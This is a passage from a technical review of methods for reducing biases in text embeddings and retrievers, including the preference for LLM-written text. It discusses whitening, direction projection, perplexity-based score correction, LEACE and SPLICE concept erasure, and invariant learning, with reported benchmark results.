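Some of the improvement therefore comes from more varied training examples. With the usual number of positives, shuffled groups reached 77.81. Adding a third positive raised this to 78.78, but adding one to SimCSE without whitening gained only 0.12 points. These results are consistent with the finding that whitening a finished SimCSE model does not help, because here the encoder learned its features with whitening in place.

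### The effect of the prompt

In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) added audio to Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, an embedding model for text, images and video. They left the model unchanged and trained a small connector that gives each recording an embedding close to that of its caption. Before this training, they standardised the caption embeddings instead of fully whitening them, because users can shorten this model's embeddings by dropping the last dimensions, and full whitening would mix the dimensions.

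At first they gave the model plain captions with a short instruction. The mean cosine between captions was 0.946, and standardisation raised recall (the share of recordings with a correct caption in the top ten results) from 47.5% to 59.0%. They then switched to the chat format that the model's developers had used in training. The mean cosine fell to between 0.61 and 0.64, and standardisation now raised recall from 59.3% to 62.6%.

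The gain thus shrank from 11.5 points to 3.3. Much of what standardisation first corrected seems to have come from using the model incorrectly. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from a separate experiment with 4,000 clips. Tonmoy and colleagues ran each setting only once and treat differences below about 2 points as ties, so the smaller gain is only modest evidence that standardisation still helps.

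### Does whitening make a retriever less biased?

None of these studies measured how strongly a retriever prefers texts of a certain length, style or source before and after whitening. They report better rankings, but rankings can improve even if these preferences don't weaken. For example, whitening may shrink a dimension whose extreme values carried only noise, while the retriever prefers polished text just as strongly as before.

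Li and colleagues came closest to such a measurement, using BERT-flow and the edit distance between paired sentences, which counts the small changes needed to turn one into the other. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" have a small edit distance but opposite meanings. On STS-B, edit distance had a correlation of −0.50 with the cosine similarity of BERT's embeddings and −0.25 with the annotators' similarity ratings. Applying BERT-flow weakened the correlation with cosine similarity to −0.28.

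Part of the correlation is legitimate, because sentences with similar wording often have similar meanings. We can estimate the rest from the published correlations by holding the annotators' ratings constant. This partial correlation weakens from −0.46 to −0.15, so the flow made BERT's similarities depend much less on wording that the ratings do not justify. However, the model was untuned, and the flow had been fitted on sentences from the same dataset. The result may not hold for a trained retriever, where the dependence on shared words comes partly from relevance labels.

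The pairs of human and machine-written passages described earlier would allow a direct test. Someone could whiten a retriever that favours the machine versions and measure its preference again. The result is hard to predict, but for a retriever that uses the dot product, we can calculate one part of it. Suppose machine rewriting shifts a passage's embedding by $\delta$. For a query $q$, the machine version then leads by $q^\top\delta$. If $\bar q$ is the average query embedding, its average lead over all queries is $\bar q^\top\delta$. After whitening, the average lead is

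$$(\bar q-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

If $\mu$ is the average of the queries alone, this is zero for every $\delta$. Subtracting the average query from each query has the same effect on the ranking as subtracting each document's average score over all queries from its score. That removes any general preference for machine-written text, along with any useful tendency to rank empty or badly formatted pages lower. A preference could still remain among queries on a particular subject. If $\mu$ comes from documents, or from queries and documents together, the average lead can shrink, grow or change sign.

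## What can be removed when the unwanted property is known?

Whitening rescales every direction in the embedding space without identifying which ones carry an unwanted property. A correction based on examples that differ in the property, such as human-written passages and machine-written versions of them, can target that property and change much less of the embedding.

### Subtracting one direction

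*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* tests the simplest correction of this kind on the five label-trained retrievers that favoured machine text. Huang and colleagues take the average difference $\bar\delta$ between the embeddings of the machine and human versions, scale it to length one, and subtract each passage's component along it:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n,\qquad n=\frac{\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|}$$

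The query embeddings stay unchanged. For every query, the machine and human versions in the pairs used to compute $\bar\delta$ then have the same average score.

A search engine's owner rarely has machine-written versions of the documents in the index, so a direction computed from other texts has to work on them. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the direction for each test collection from the eleven other collections, using 100 pairs from each. The table shows the percentage of the top five results written by humans minus the percentage written by machines, averaged over 14 datasets.

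| Retriever | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.014 | 13% |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.039 | 39% |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.055 | 53% |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.071 | 62% |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.067 | 68% |

On the five datasets in the main comparison, the range is 10% to 67%. ANCE's result looks better than it is, because preferences in opposite directions cancel in the average. Its preference reversed from −0.025 to +0.095 on SciFact and weakened from −0.200 to −0.126 on FEVER. If we average the absolute values instead, 39% remains for ANCE.

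One direction captures little of what rewriting does to an individual passage. For a FEVER passage with the average cosine of 0.15, removing the average direction takes away only $0.15^2$, or about 2%, of the squared length of the difference between the two versions. If rewriting shifts a passage the opposite way, removing the average direction could even help the machine version. Huang and colleagues suggest removing several directions but report no test of this.

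They also repeated the procedure on five datasets with text by Qwen3-32B instead of Llama 2. The preference shrank in 23 of 25 cases, and between 24% and 52% of it remained, depending on the retriever. The other two cases had almost no preference to begin with. The method therefore works for a second text generator, but this doesn't establish that a direction computed from Llama 2's writing would remove a preference for Qwen's.

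An earlier version of the paper also measured ranking quality, using a direction estimated from 1,000 pairs per dataset. NDCG@5, averaged over five datasets, fell by only 0.001 to 0.003 for each retriever. The largest loss on any one dataset was for ANCE on MS MARCO, where NDCG@5 fell from 0.590 to 0.568. The projection overcorrected in that case, changing the preference from −0.042 to +0.168.

### Correcting the score

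Wang and colleagues, who attribute the preference to perplexity, leave the embeddings alone and correct the score:

$$\tilde s(q,d)=s(q,d)-\hat\beta\,P(d)$$

Here $P(d)$ is the document's perplexity and $\hat\beta$ is the slope from their two-stage regression. The slope is usually negative, so the correction raises the scores of less predictable documents. To estimate the slope, they take 128 training examples, have Llama 2 rewrite the relevant document in each, and compute the score and perplexity of both versions. They call the method Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC). Perplexity doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute it in advance and store it with the embeddings.

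Wang and colleagues estimated the slope on web search data and applied it to three collections. The table gives relative Δ for the top three results before and after the correction. Negative values again mean that machine text ranks higher.

| Retriever | DL19 (web search) | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → 4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → 32.1 |
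| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → 9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → 1.1 |

The correction always moves the rankings towards human text, but the size of the shift suits some collections better than others. On SCIDOCS, four of the six retrievers end up with a larger bias than before, now in favour of human text. The regressions described earlier suggest that this happens because the slope differs between collections. For BERT, it was −9.32 on DL19 but only −2.44 on SCIDOCS, so a slope estimated on web search data makes the correction almost four times too large on SCIDOCS.

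TREC-COVID doesn't fit this explanation. BERT's slope on that collection was even smaller, at −1.69, so the correction should have overshot by more. Yet machine text still ranked higher afterwards. Here again, an average over all relevant documents doesn't reliably describe the few at the top.

Ranking quality fell in 14 of the 18 combinations, usually by less than 2 points of NDCG@3 (multiplied by 100). The exception was BERT on TREC-COVID, where it dropped from 53.7 to 45.9. Wang and colleagues applied the same slopes to SciFact with rewrites by Llama 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The bias shrank in 19 of 24 cases, and quality changed by at most 1.4 points. But 15 of the 24 corrected rankings favoured human text, and BERT's bias with Mistral's text grew from 0.7 before the correction to 13.1 after it.

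Users can choose a smaller $\hat\beta$ to weaken the correction, and Wang and colleagues discuss whether to correct at all. Readers may be better served by a rewrite that is more coherent than the original, but authors may stop writing if their work is never found. Wang and colleagues also concede that perplexity may be related to relevance, since an incoherent document is less useful. They consider ignoring differences in perplexity only below some threshold, where text is more predictable than human writing usually is.

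In a direct comparison on five datasets, Huang and colleagues found that 51.2% of the preference remained after their projection and 64.5% after CDC. Most of the difference comes from ANCE, where 14% remained after the projection and 83% after CDC. For DRAGON, RetroMAE and TAS-B, the two methods are within two percentage points of each other. Such similar results are a little surprising, because CDC changes a document's score by the same amount for every query, while the effect of the projection depends on the query.

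### Linear concept erasure

Both corrections are designed for a difference between two groups of texts. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also works for properties with several categories, such as language, and for numerical ones, such as length. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Fan, Tian and colleagues applied it to text embeddings in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025).

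LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the property from the new embeddings with a lower loss than a classifier that ignores the embeddings altogether. This is equivalent to every dimension having zero covariance with the property. Many transformations achieve this, including one that sets every embedding to zero, so LEACE picks the one that changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance. It has an exact formula:

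$$x'=x-W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu),\qquad W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean $\mu$ and whitens the embedding with $W$ (ZCA whitening). $\Pi$ then projects the result onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{xc}$, where $\Sigma_{xc}$ holds the covariances between the embedding's dimensions and the property. These columns are the whitened directions that are correlated with the property. $W^{-1}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original embedding, so all other directions keep their original scale. For a property with $k$ categories, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions, so erasing the difference between two languages removes only one direction.

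The whitening step matters because embedding dimensions are correlated with each other. In the whitening example, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. Suppose the property has a covariance of 1 with the first coordinate and 0 with the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero would satisfy the guarantee, and the embedding $(3,1)$ would become $(0,1)$. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second coordinate and has no covariance with the property, so $(3,1)$ becomes $(0.8,1)$. The average squared change is 1.8, compared with 5 for setting the coordinate to zero.

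Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that when a property has only two categories, subtracting the direction of the average difference gives the same guarantee. The projection of Huang and colleagues therefore meets it on the 1,100 pairs used to compute the direction. But the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the transformation. In a new collection, the average difference between human and machine text may point in a somewhat different direction, in which case much of the preference remains.

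For a fixed query, a dot product is a linear function of the document's embedding. So if the guarantee holds for a whole collection, two categories of document have the same average score for every query, but one category could still dominate the top results.

### Texts from several sources or languages

Fan and colleagues describe a political scientist who embeds senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills, then clusters them to find topics. Many of the clusters contain almost only tweets or almost only bill summaries. They suggest that this happens partly because developers often train embedding models on batches from a single source. Within such a batch, the loss compares only documents from that source, so it doesn't train the model to make texts from different sources comparable.

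Suppose that the embedding of every German text is a content vector plus a vector $\ell$, the embedding of every Italian text is a content vector minus $\ell$, and all content vectors are orthogonal to $\ell$. Language then adds $\|\ell\|^2$ to the dot product of two German texts and subtracts the same amount from the dot product of a German and an Italian text. An Italian translation will rank first for a German text only if the dot product of their content vectors is more than $2\|\ell\|^2$ higher than for any other German text. This affects the ranking only in collections that mix languages. If the collection contained only Italian texts, language would lower every score equally and leave the order unchanged.

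Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models on texts whose source or language they knew. In one group of tests, they clustered newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that experts had assigned to 21 policy topics. They measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. When they combined all three sources, erasing source information from the embeddings raised purity for every model, from 0.33 to 0.48 for GIST-small (the best result) and from 0.21 to 0.30 for E5-large. Purity also rose for every model on each pair of sources, although E5-small gained only 0.001 on executive orders and newspapers.

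In the second group, each text had a counterpart about the same event, and the model had to find that counterpart among all the texts. The table shows how often the counterpart ranked first, before and after erasure. The Supreme Court texts are English case summaries from different publishers, and the Swiss texts are official summaries of the same decisions in different languages.

| Texts | MiniLM | Nomic-v2 | E5-large |
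|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 23% → 31% | 25% → 38% | 21% → 38% |
| US Supreme Court, LexisNexis and Oyez | 65% → 69% | 77% → 82% | 64% → 79% |
| US Supreme Court, Oyez and Wikipedia | 62% → 75% | 66% → 82% | 49% → 79% |
| Swiss court, German and Italian | 0.3% → 2% | 60% → 77% | 18% → 83% |
| Swiss court, German and French | 1% → 3% | 60% → 77% | 30% → 85% |
| Swiss court, French and Italian | 4% → 26% | 97% → 98% | 83% → 98% |

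E5-large does far worse than Nomic-v2 on German and Italian before erasure but better afterwards. Its embeddings must already have matched the content of the two languages well, but the difference between the languages hid the match. Erasure cannot add content that a model never captured, and MiniLM, an English model, still finds almost none of the German counterparts after erasure.

These gains are large, but Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same texts they then searched or clustered. They used only the source or language labels, not the topics or pairings, so this is a fair test for a researcher with a fixed collection. A search engine that keeps adding documents would have to use an eraser fitted on older ones.

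The percentage gains were larger where the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounted for more of the total variance, with a correlation of 0.79 across the paired tests. In the German and French summaries, the first component separates the two languages almost perfectly. Whitening would shrink such a direction without removing it. Fan and colleagues also tried deleting leading components without using labels. This helped less consistently and substantially lowered scores on other benchmarks.

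LEACE itself did no such damage. They applied two erasers, one fitted on bills and newspapers and one on LexisNexis and Wikipedia, to the embeddings of MiniLM and E5-base-v2 on public benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Average scores stayed about the same, which is perhaps not surprising, since each eraser removes only one direction out of several hundred. The benefit didn't carry over to these benchmarks either. They had expected the legal eraser to help with legal search, but only one task improved slightly, from 0.197 to 0.218.

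Two results suggest more caution about erasure in ordinary search. When Fan and colleagues erased the news outlet from pairs of English articles, matching did not improve. Many of the dozens of outlets had only a handful of articles, too few to estimate how each outlet shifts the embeddings. They also cite a 2024 study that erased language from a multilingual search system, with mixed results. Fan and colleagues used queries that were documents like those in the collection. They suspect that erasure may work less well with short queries, which differ from documents in form as well as language.

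### When the property is correlated with meaning

The court summaries are well suited to erasure because the sources and languages cover the same cases. In the 1,000 burn passages from the beginning, however, polish correlates with helpfulness, so a direction that predicts polish also predicts helpfulness. The table shows what happens to the four kinds of passage, with helpfulness as the first coordinate and polish as the second. The last column shows the results for SPLICE, a variant of LEACE.

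| Passage | Number | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, polished | 450 | (1, 5) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 2.22) |
| Helpful, plain | 50 | (1, −5) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 20) |
| Unhelpful, polished | 50 | (−1, 5) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −20) |
| Unhelpful, plain | 450 | (−1, −5) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −2.22) |

LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero, but it also has to change the first, which predicts polish because helpful passages are usually polished. The first coordinate's variance falls from 1 to 0.36, so almost two thirds of the variation in helpfulness disappears. For a query for helpfulness alone, polish is now a disadvantage, since a plain helpful passage scores 1.8 and a polished helpful one 0.2.

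The example also shows how narrow the guarantee is. A classifier that labels a passage polished whenever its first coordinate is positive is still right 90% of the time. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the loss, which also depends on how confident the classifier is. The 100 exceptions lie nine times as far from zero as the other passages, so a linear classifier that used this coordinate would be most confident where it is wrong. A nonlinear classifier could identify polish without error, since the coordinate has a different value for each kind of passage.

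Fitting LEACE on balanced data avoids the loss of meaning. With 250 passages of each kind, LEACE removes only the second coordinate and leaves helpfulness at ±1. A collection that pairs human and machine versions of each passage is nearly balanced, because both versions have nearly the same meaning.

SPLICE, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, is another option when balanced data is not available. It adds a second condition to LEACE's, that each dimension must keep its original covariance with the main task's label. Among the linear transformations that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE again picks the one that changes the embeddings least. In the burn example, the covariances with helpfulness stay at 1 and 4, whereas LEACE reduces them to 0.36 and 0.

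But SPLICE doesn't recover the lost information. In the table, its embeddings are LEACE's, stretched and rotated, and the plain helpful passage still scores nine times as high as the polished one. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove more generally that a new linear classifier, fitted after the erasure without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions with either method. As with whitening, the choice of method affects a probe only through the penalty.

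In experiments with a penalty, SPLICE did better than LEACE. One experiment fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors from short biographies and erased gender from its embeddings. Another did the same with a multilingual E5 model, using toxic comments as the task and language as the erased property. SPLICE's lead in accuracy and worst-group accuracy on balanced test data grew as the correlation between the label and the erased property in the training data increased.

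The choice also matters when nobody refits the final layer, as in a language model. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Some words for professions suggest a gender only by stereotype, while others, such as "waitress", state it. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. After either LEACE or SPLICE, the factor was below 1, so the stereotype no longer pushed the model towards "he". The factor for stated gender, which should stay high, fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLICE. SPLICE also distorted this factor in Llama 2 7B, raising it from 15.7 to 24.3.

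A retriever doesn't refit anything either, so it could in principle benefit from SPLICE. But SPLICE needs a single task label so that it can preserve the label's covariance with the embeddings, and in search the right answer changes with every query.

*Controllable Feature Whitening* (2025) deals with the same conflict during classifier training. It uses whitening to remove the linear correlation between the features for the label and those for the unwanted property. Its experiments are on images, and it is still unclear whether the method works as well for text.

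All these methods require someone to name the property and label examples of it. A text's language and publisher are usually recorded, and a language model can produce machine-written versions. It is harder to label texts for the mixture of tone, format and subject that annotators happened to favour. Fan and colleagues tried generating such features automatically and erasing them, but this did not measurably improve search or similarity results.

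## Can causal and spurious features be told apart when nobody has labelled them?

LEACE needs labels for the unwanted property. Whitening does not, but its effect on a classifier depends on the spurious features having high variance. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show that it is impossible to find the spurious features from ordinary training data alone.

Translated to the burn passages, their example has two worlds. In the instruction world, annotators mark a passage as useful if it says what to do, but they make mistakes, so the label matches the presence of an instruction only 75% of the time. An editor later polishes most of the useful passages and few of the others, so polish matches the label 85% of the time. In the style world, annotators mark well-written passages as useful, and the label matches polish 85% of the time. The editor then adds instructions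 mostly to useful passages, so that instructions match the label 75% of the time. If half of 10,000 passages are useful, both worlds produce the same data:

| Features that match the label | Passages |
|---|---|
| Instruction and polish | 6,375 |
| Polish only | 2,125 |
| Instruction only | 1,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

In the instruction world, polish is spurious, while in the style world it is causal. A method that uses only these data learns the same classifier in both worlds, so it must rely on a spurious feature in at least one of them.

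Decorrelation does not solve this problem. If we code both features and the label as ±1, the two features have a correlation of 0.35. Whitening removes that correlation, but both features still predict the label, and a least-squares fit still gives polish a weight of 0.60 and the instruction 0.29. The classifier therefore follows polish whenever the two disagree, which is a mistake in the instruction world. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for data from a process like this one, another process with different causal features could have produced the same distribution.

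More information can settle the question. The most direct approach is to rewrite some polished passages in plain words and ask the annotators to judge them again, since their verdicts should change only if style affects their judgments. Group labels also help, but someone must already know that polish is the property to label. Other methods compare data from several sources or make assumptions about what spurious features look like.

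### Several environments

An environment is a setting in which the data were collected, such as a website or a year. Suppose two websites with different editors each supply half of the passages. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | Instruction, site A | Instruction, site B | Polish, site A | Polish, site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction world | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
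| Style world | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The causal feature predicts the label equally well at both sites, while the spurious one depends on the editor. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference. It looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_k\left[R_k(\text{shared classifier})-R_k(\text{classifier fitted to environment }k)\right]$$

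where $R_k$ is the contribution of environment $k$ to the average loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

In the instruction world, a classifier that uses only the instruction has a penalty of zero. One that uses only polish would be 85% confident at both sites, when 80% and 90% would be correct, which gives it a penalty of 0.010 before multiplying by $\lambda$. But its loss on the pooled data is 0.14 lower, so training favours the instruction over polish only if $\lambda$ is above 14. When environments differ this little, the penalty can easily be too weak to favour the causal feature.

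If the environments don't differ, they provide no evidence about which features are causal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers data in which environments can differ only in how the spurious features shift with the label, and proves that if this shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the causal features. The paper's main guarantee requires the environments to differ along every direction in which spurious features vary. The differences between the averages of $E$ environments span at most $E-1$ directions, so a style that varied freely along 50 directions would require at least 51 environments. Fewer can be enough if the variation has a simpler structure.

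Many datasets have no environment labels, so some methods try to infer them. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduces EIIL, which first trains an ordinary classifier and then splits the data by whether its predictions are correct. If the classifier relies on the spurious feature, the split separates examples where that feature matches the label from those where it doesn't.

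Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on coloured images of handwritten digits with the same probabilities as in the two worlds. Either the digit's shape or its colour was causal, and in the test images the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environments given? | Accuracy, shape causal | Accuracy, colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
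| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the causal feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL works when the ordinary classifier relies on the spurious feature, but fails when that classifier relies on the causal one. Only IRM, which is given the environments, does well in both cases. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) likewise concludes that inferred groups are reliable only under further assumptions about how spurious and causal features are related.

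Lin and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses other recorded information, such as the time or place of each example. Their method uses this information to search for the split of the data that makes the penalty largest, then trains the model to reduce the penalty on that split. For documents, the publication date or website could serve the same purpose if the spurious correlation changes with it.

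### A sparse classifier from one domain

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *IMO*, use training data from only one domain. Instead of comparing environments, they assume that a small set of features determines the label in every domain. They fit a mask to the output of a transformer layer, with a trainable weight $r_i$ and threshold $s_i$ for each dimension:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}r_i&\text{if }|r_i|\ge s_i\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

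The model multiplies each dimension by a mask value $m_i$. A penalty of $\sum_i e^{-s_i}$ pushes the thresholds $s_i$ up, so dimensions that contribute little to the predictions drop out. Training starts at the top layer, freezes that layer's mask, and moves down one layer at a time. An attention step then gives more weight to the tokens whose remaining features are most useful.

Their justification is that a non-causal feature adds nothing once the causal features are known, so removing it lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. This argument holds only if the embedding contains the causal features precisely. In the earlier example with noisy helpfulness, polish predicted the training labels better than helpfulness did, so a mask that could keep only one of the two features would keep polish.

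The method nevertheless improved accuracy when Feng and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one of four collections of reviews or tweets and tested them on the others. Accuracy averaged 91.8% over the 12 combinations, compared with 85.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, BART. The advantage was larger with less data. With 1,000 Amazon reviews to train on, average accuracy on the other collections was 88.2% with the method and 68.4% without it.

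Sparsity alone doesn't explain these gains. The model still reached 89.0% accuracy without the masks. When Feng and colleagues trained all the masks at once, accuracy fell to 71.9%, far below ordinary fine-tuning.

They also trained a new classifier on the features that the masks had discarded. After training on Yelp reviews, it was 11.2 points less accurate on tweets than on Yelp, while the full method lost 4.3 points. The discarded features therefore transferred less well, as spurious features would. But the new classifier was also less accurate than the full method on Yelp (89.0% against 95.9%), so some of the discarded features may have been weak predictors rather than spurious ones.

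### A hidden common cause

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, also work with a single dataset. They call a feature a sufficient cause of a label if adding it would produce the label, and a necessary cause if removing it would take the label away. Adding a dog's face to a picture makes it a picture of a dog, but adding grass doesn't, even if most dogs in the training data stand on grass. The probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient is at least

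$$P(y\mid\text{feature added})-P(y\mid\text{feature removed})$$

These are the effects of changing the text or image, which a fixed dataset doesn't show directly. Wang and Jordan estimate them by assuming that the words of a text are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, and that the label depends only on the text. Their algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, first estimates the common cause for each text by fitting a statistical model to the word counts, without using labels. It then looks for combinations of words that still predict the label when the common cause is held constant. A penalty excludes combinations that the common cause predicts almost perfectly, since the data can't show what would happen if they varied on their own.

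CAUSAL-REP was tested on reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp, with the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" planted in positive training reviews to create a spurious correlation of about 0.9. Logistic regression ranked the planted words among the most informative and did much worse on reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP was about equally accurate with and without them.

The four words tended to occur together, so the estimated common cause could account for them. A single planted word would create a much weaker pattern. The method therefore makes its own assumption that spurious features vary with many other words, while causal features also vary independently. If a spurious and a causal feature always occur together, CAUSAL-REP keeps neither.

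Real reviews showed that the method can be costly. Wang and Jordan used three datasets that come with both ordinary and counterfactual test sets.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, logistic regression | Ordinary test, CAUSAL-REP | Counterfactual test, logistic regression | Counterfactual test, CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
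| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

On Kindle reviews, the method lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points and raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10. These text experiments used word counts, so they provide little evidence about neural embeddings.

### Switching off one feature at a time

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) applies the idea of necessary and sufficient causes to BERT embeddings. Zhou and Zhu first fine-tune BERT with a covariance penalty like the one described earlier, so that each dimension of the final embedding carries different information. They then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer with two additions.

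One addition is a set of "counterfactual" embeddings, each with one dimension set to zero. Training rewards the classifier when the right label is more probable with a dimension than without it. (The published formula subtracts the probability of a *wrong* label without the dimension, which seems to be a misprint.) The other addition gives more weight to examples that the first classifier got wrong.

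Setting a dimension to zero shows whether the classifier relies on it, but not whether it determines the label. If a classifier relies on polish, removing polish changes its predictions, so polish looks like a cause of the label even when it is spurious. Any information that could distinguish causal from spurious features must therefore come mainly from the weights.

In the two-worlds example, the first classifier relies on polish and gets 1,500 passages wrong. The weighting gives these passages the same total weight as the ones it got right, so polish now matches the label only half the time. Instructions still match the label 75% of the time, so the retrained classifier relies on them instead. This happens in both worlds, which improves the classifier in the instruction world but makes it worse in the style world. Like EIIL, the weighting depends on the spurious feature being the one a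 model learns first.

That assumption often seems to hold in benchmarks, which researchers build or choose because ordinary training fails on them. The table shows worst-group accuracy. JTT and AFR are two older methods that also give more weight to examples the first model did poorly on.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | JTT | AFR | Zhou and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mentions of gender, race and similar | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
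| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Yelp, rewritten | Style of Hemingway or Shakespeare | 85.0% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| Beer reviews | Comments on aroma or appearance | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Zhou and Zhu ran each of their own experiments only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Group-DRO, which uses group labels during training, reached 69.9% on CivilComments and 77.7% on MultiNLI, so labels helped on only one of the two datasets. Lin and colleagues point out that JTT also needs some labels, because it uses a small labelled set to choose its settings.

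The Yelp result is the most relevant to writing style. In the training data, reviews with low ratings are written in the style of Hemingway and those with high ratings in the style of Shakespeare. The covariance penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%, and the counterfactual embeddings alone raised it to 85.8%. The penalty may have helped a little, but a 1.6-point gain in one run is weak evidence.

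### Features that a classifier needs

The MultiNLI result is different because negation often does affect whether one sentence contradicts another. Joshi and colleagues therefore divide spurious features into two types. An irrelevant feature, such as the director's name in a film review, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. Removing a necessary feature, such as "not", often changes the label, but the feature doesn't determine the label on its own. A model should ignore the director's name but has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

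One way to estimate whether a feature is necessary for a label is to replace it with something else that fits the context and check whether the label changes. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence reduces the word overlap and removes the entailment. Overlap is therefore usually necessary for entailment, although a synonym can reduce it without changing the label.

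A necessary feature may correlate with the label in the training data both because it affects the label and because of a peculiarity of the dataset. For example, negation can create a contradiction, but the people who wrote MultiNLI's sentences also tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction.

Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in RoBERTa-large. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some MultiNLI sentences, mostly those labelled "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap. They removed each feature from the embeddings by repeatedly fitting a linear classifier to predict it and projecting out the direction the classifier used. Removing "!!" hardly affected accuracy on the main task. Accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply once overlap was largely removed, which took about 300 rounds.

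Balancing the data also had different effects for overlap and "!!". A model trained only on sentence pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, did poorly on pairs with low overlap. It had no reason to associate overlap with any label, but the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. With little overlap, a model may need to know, for example, that northern Canada is cold. A model trained only on pairs with "!!", or only on pairs without it, did about equally well on the other group.

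Overlap also remained about as easy to recover from the embeddings after balancing. On a measure that is higher when a feature is easier to recover, overlap scored 3.5 after ordinary training and 3.6 after balancing, while "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2. Two other debiasing methods left "!!" at 42.9 and 48.5, so debiasing doesn't always make an irrelevant feature harder to recover.

In benchmarks, it is therefore not a fault for an embedding to contain a necessary feature, or for a prediction to change when someone deletes "not". Worst-group accuracy is still a reasonable measure, because a high score requires correct answers both with and without negation. But benchmarks shouldn't aim for equal accuracy in all groups, since the rare groups may contain harder sentences, such as double negations. Zhou and Zhu's improvement on MultiNLI may therefore mean that their classifier handles negation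 better rather than ignoring it.

The size of the problem also depends on the test. On sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time in HANS and 93.6% in MultiNLI's own validation data. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so some of the model's errors there come from unfamiliar grammar.

The same distinction applies to search. If "cut" replaces "burn" in a passage about treating burns, the passage shares fewer words with the query and no longer answers it. Shared words are often necessary for relevance, while the position of the answer is irrelevant. But someone has to judge the edited examples to apply the definitions. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories don't tell developers which training method to use for necessary features.

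### Differences between training datasets

Feng and colleagues, Wang and Jordan, and Zhou and Zhu all tested their methods on classification and not on retrieval. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *REZE*, include retrieval and use current embedding models. They address a practical problem in adapting a general model to a field such as finance, where developers may have only a collection of small datasets for different tasks. Training on the mixture before fine-tuning on the target task often makes the model worse. REZE treats each dataset somewhat like an environment and limits what the model learns from the differences between them:

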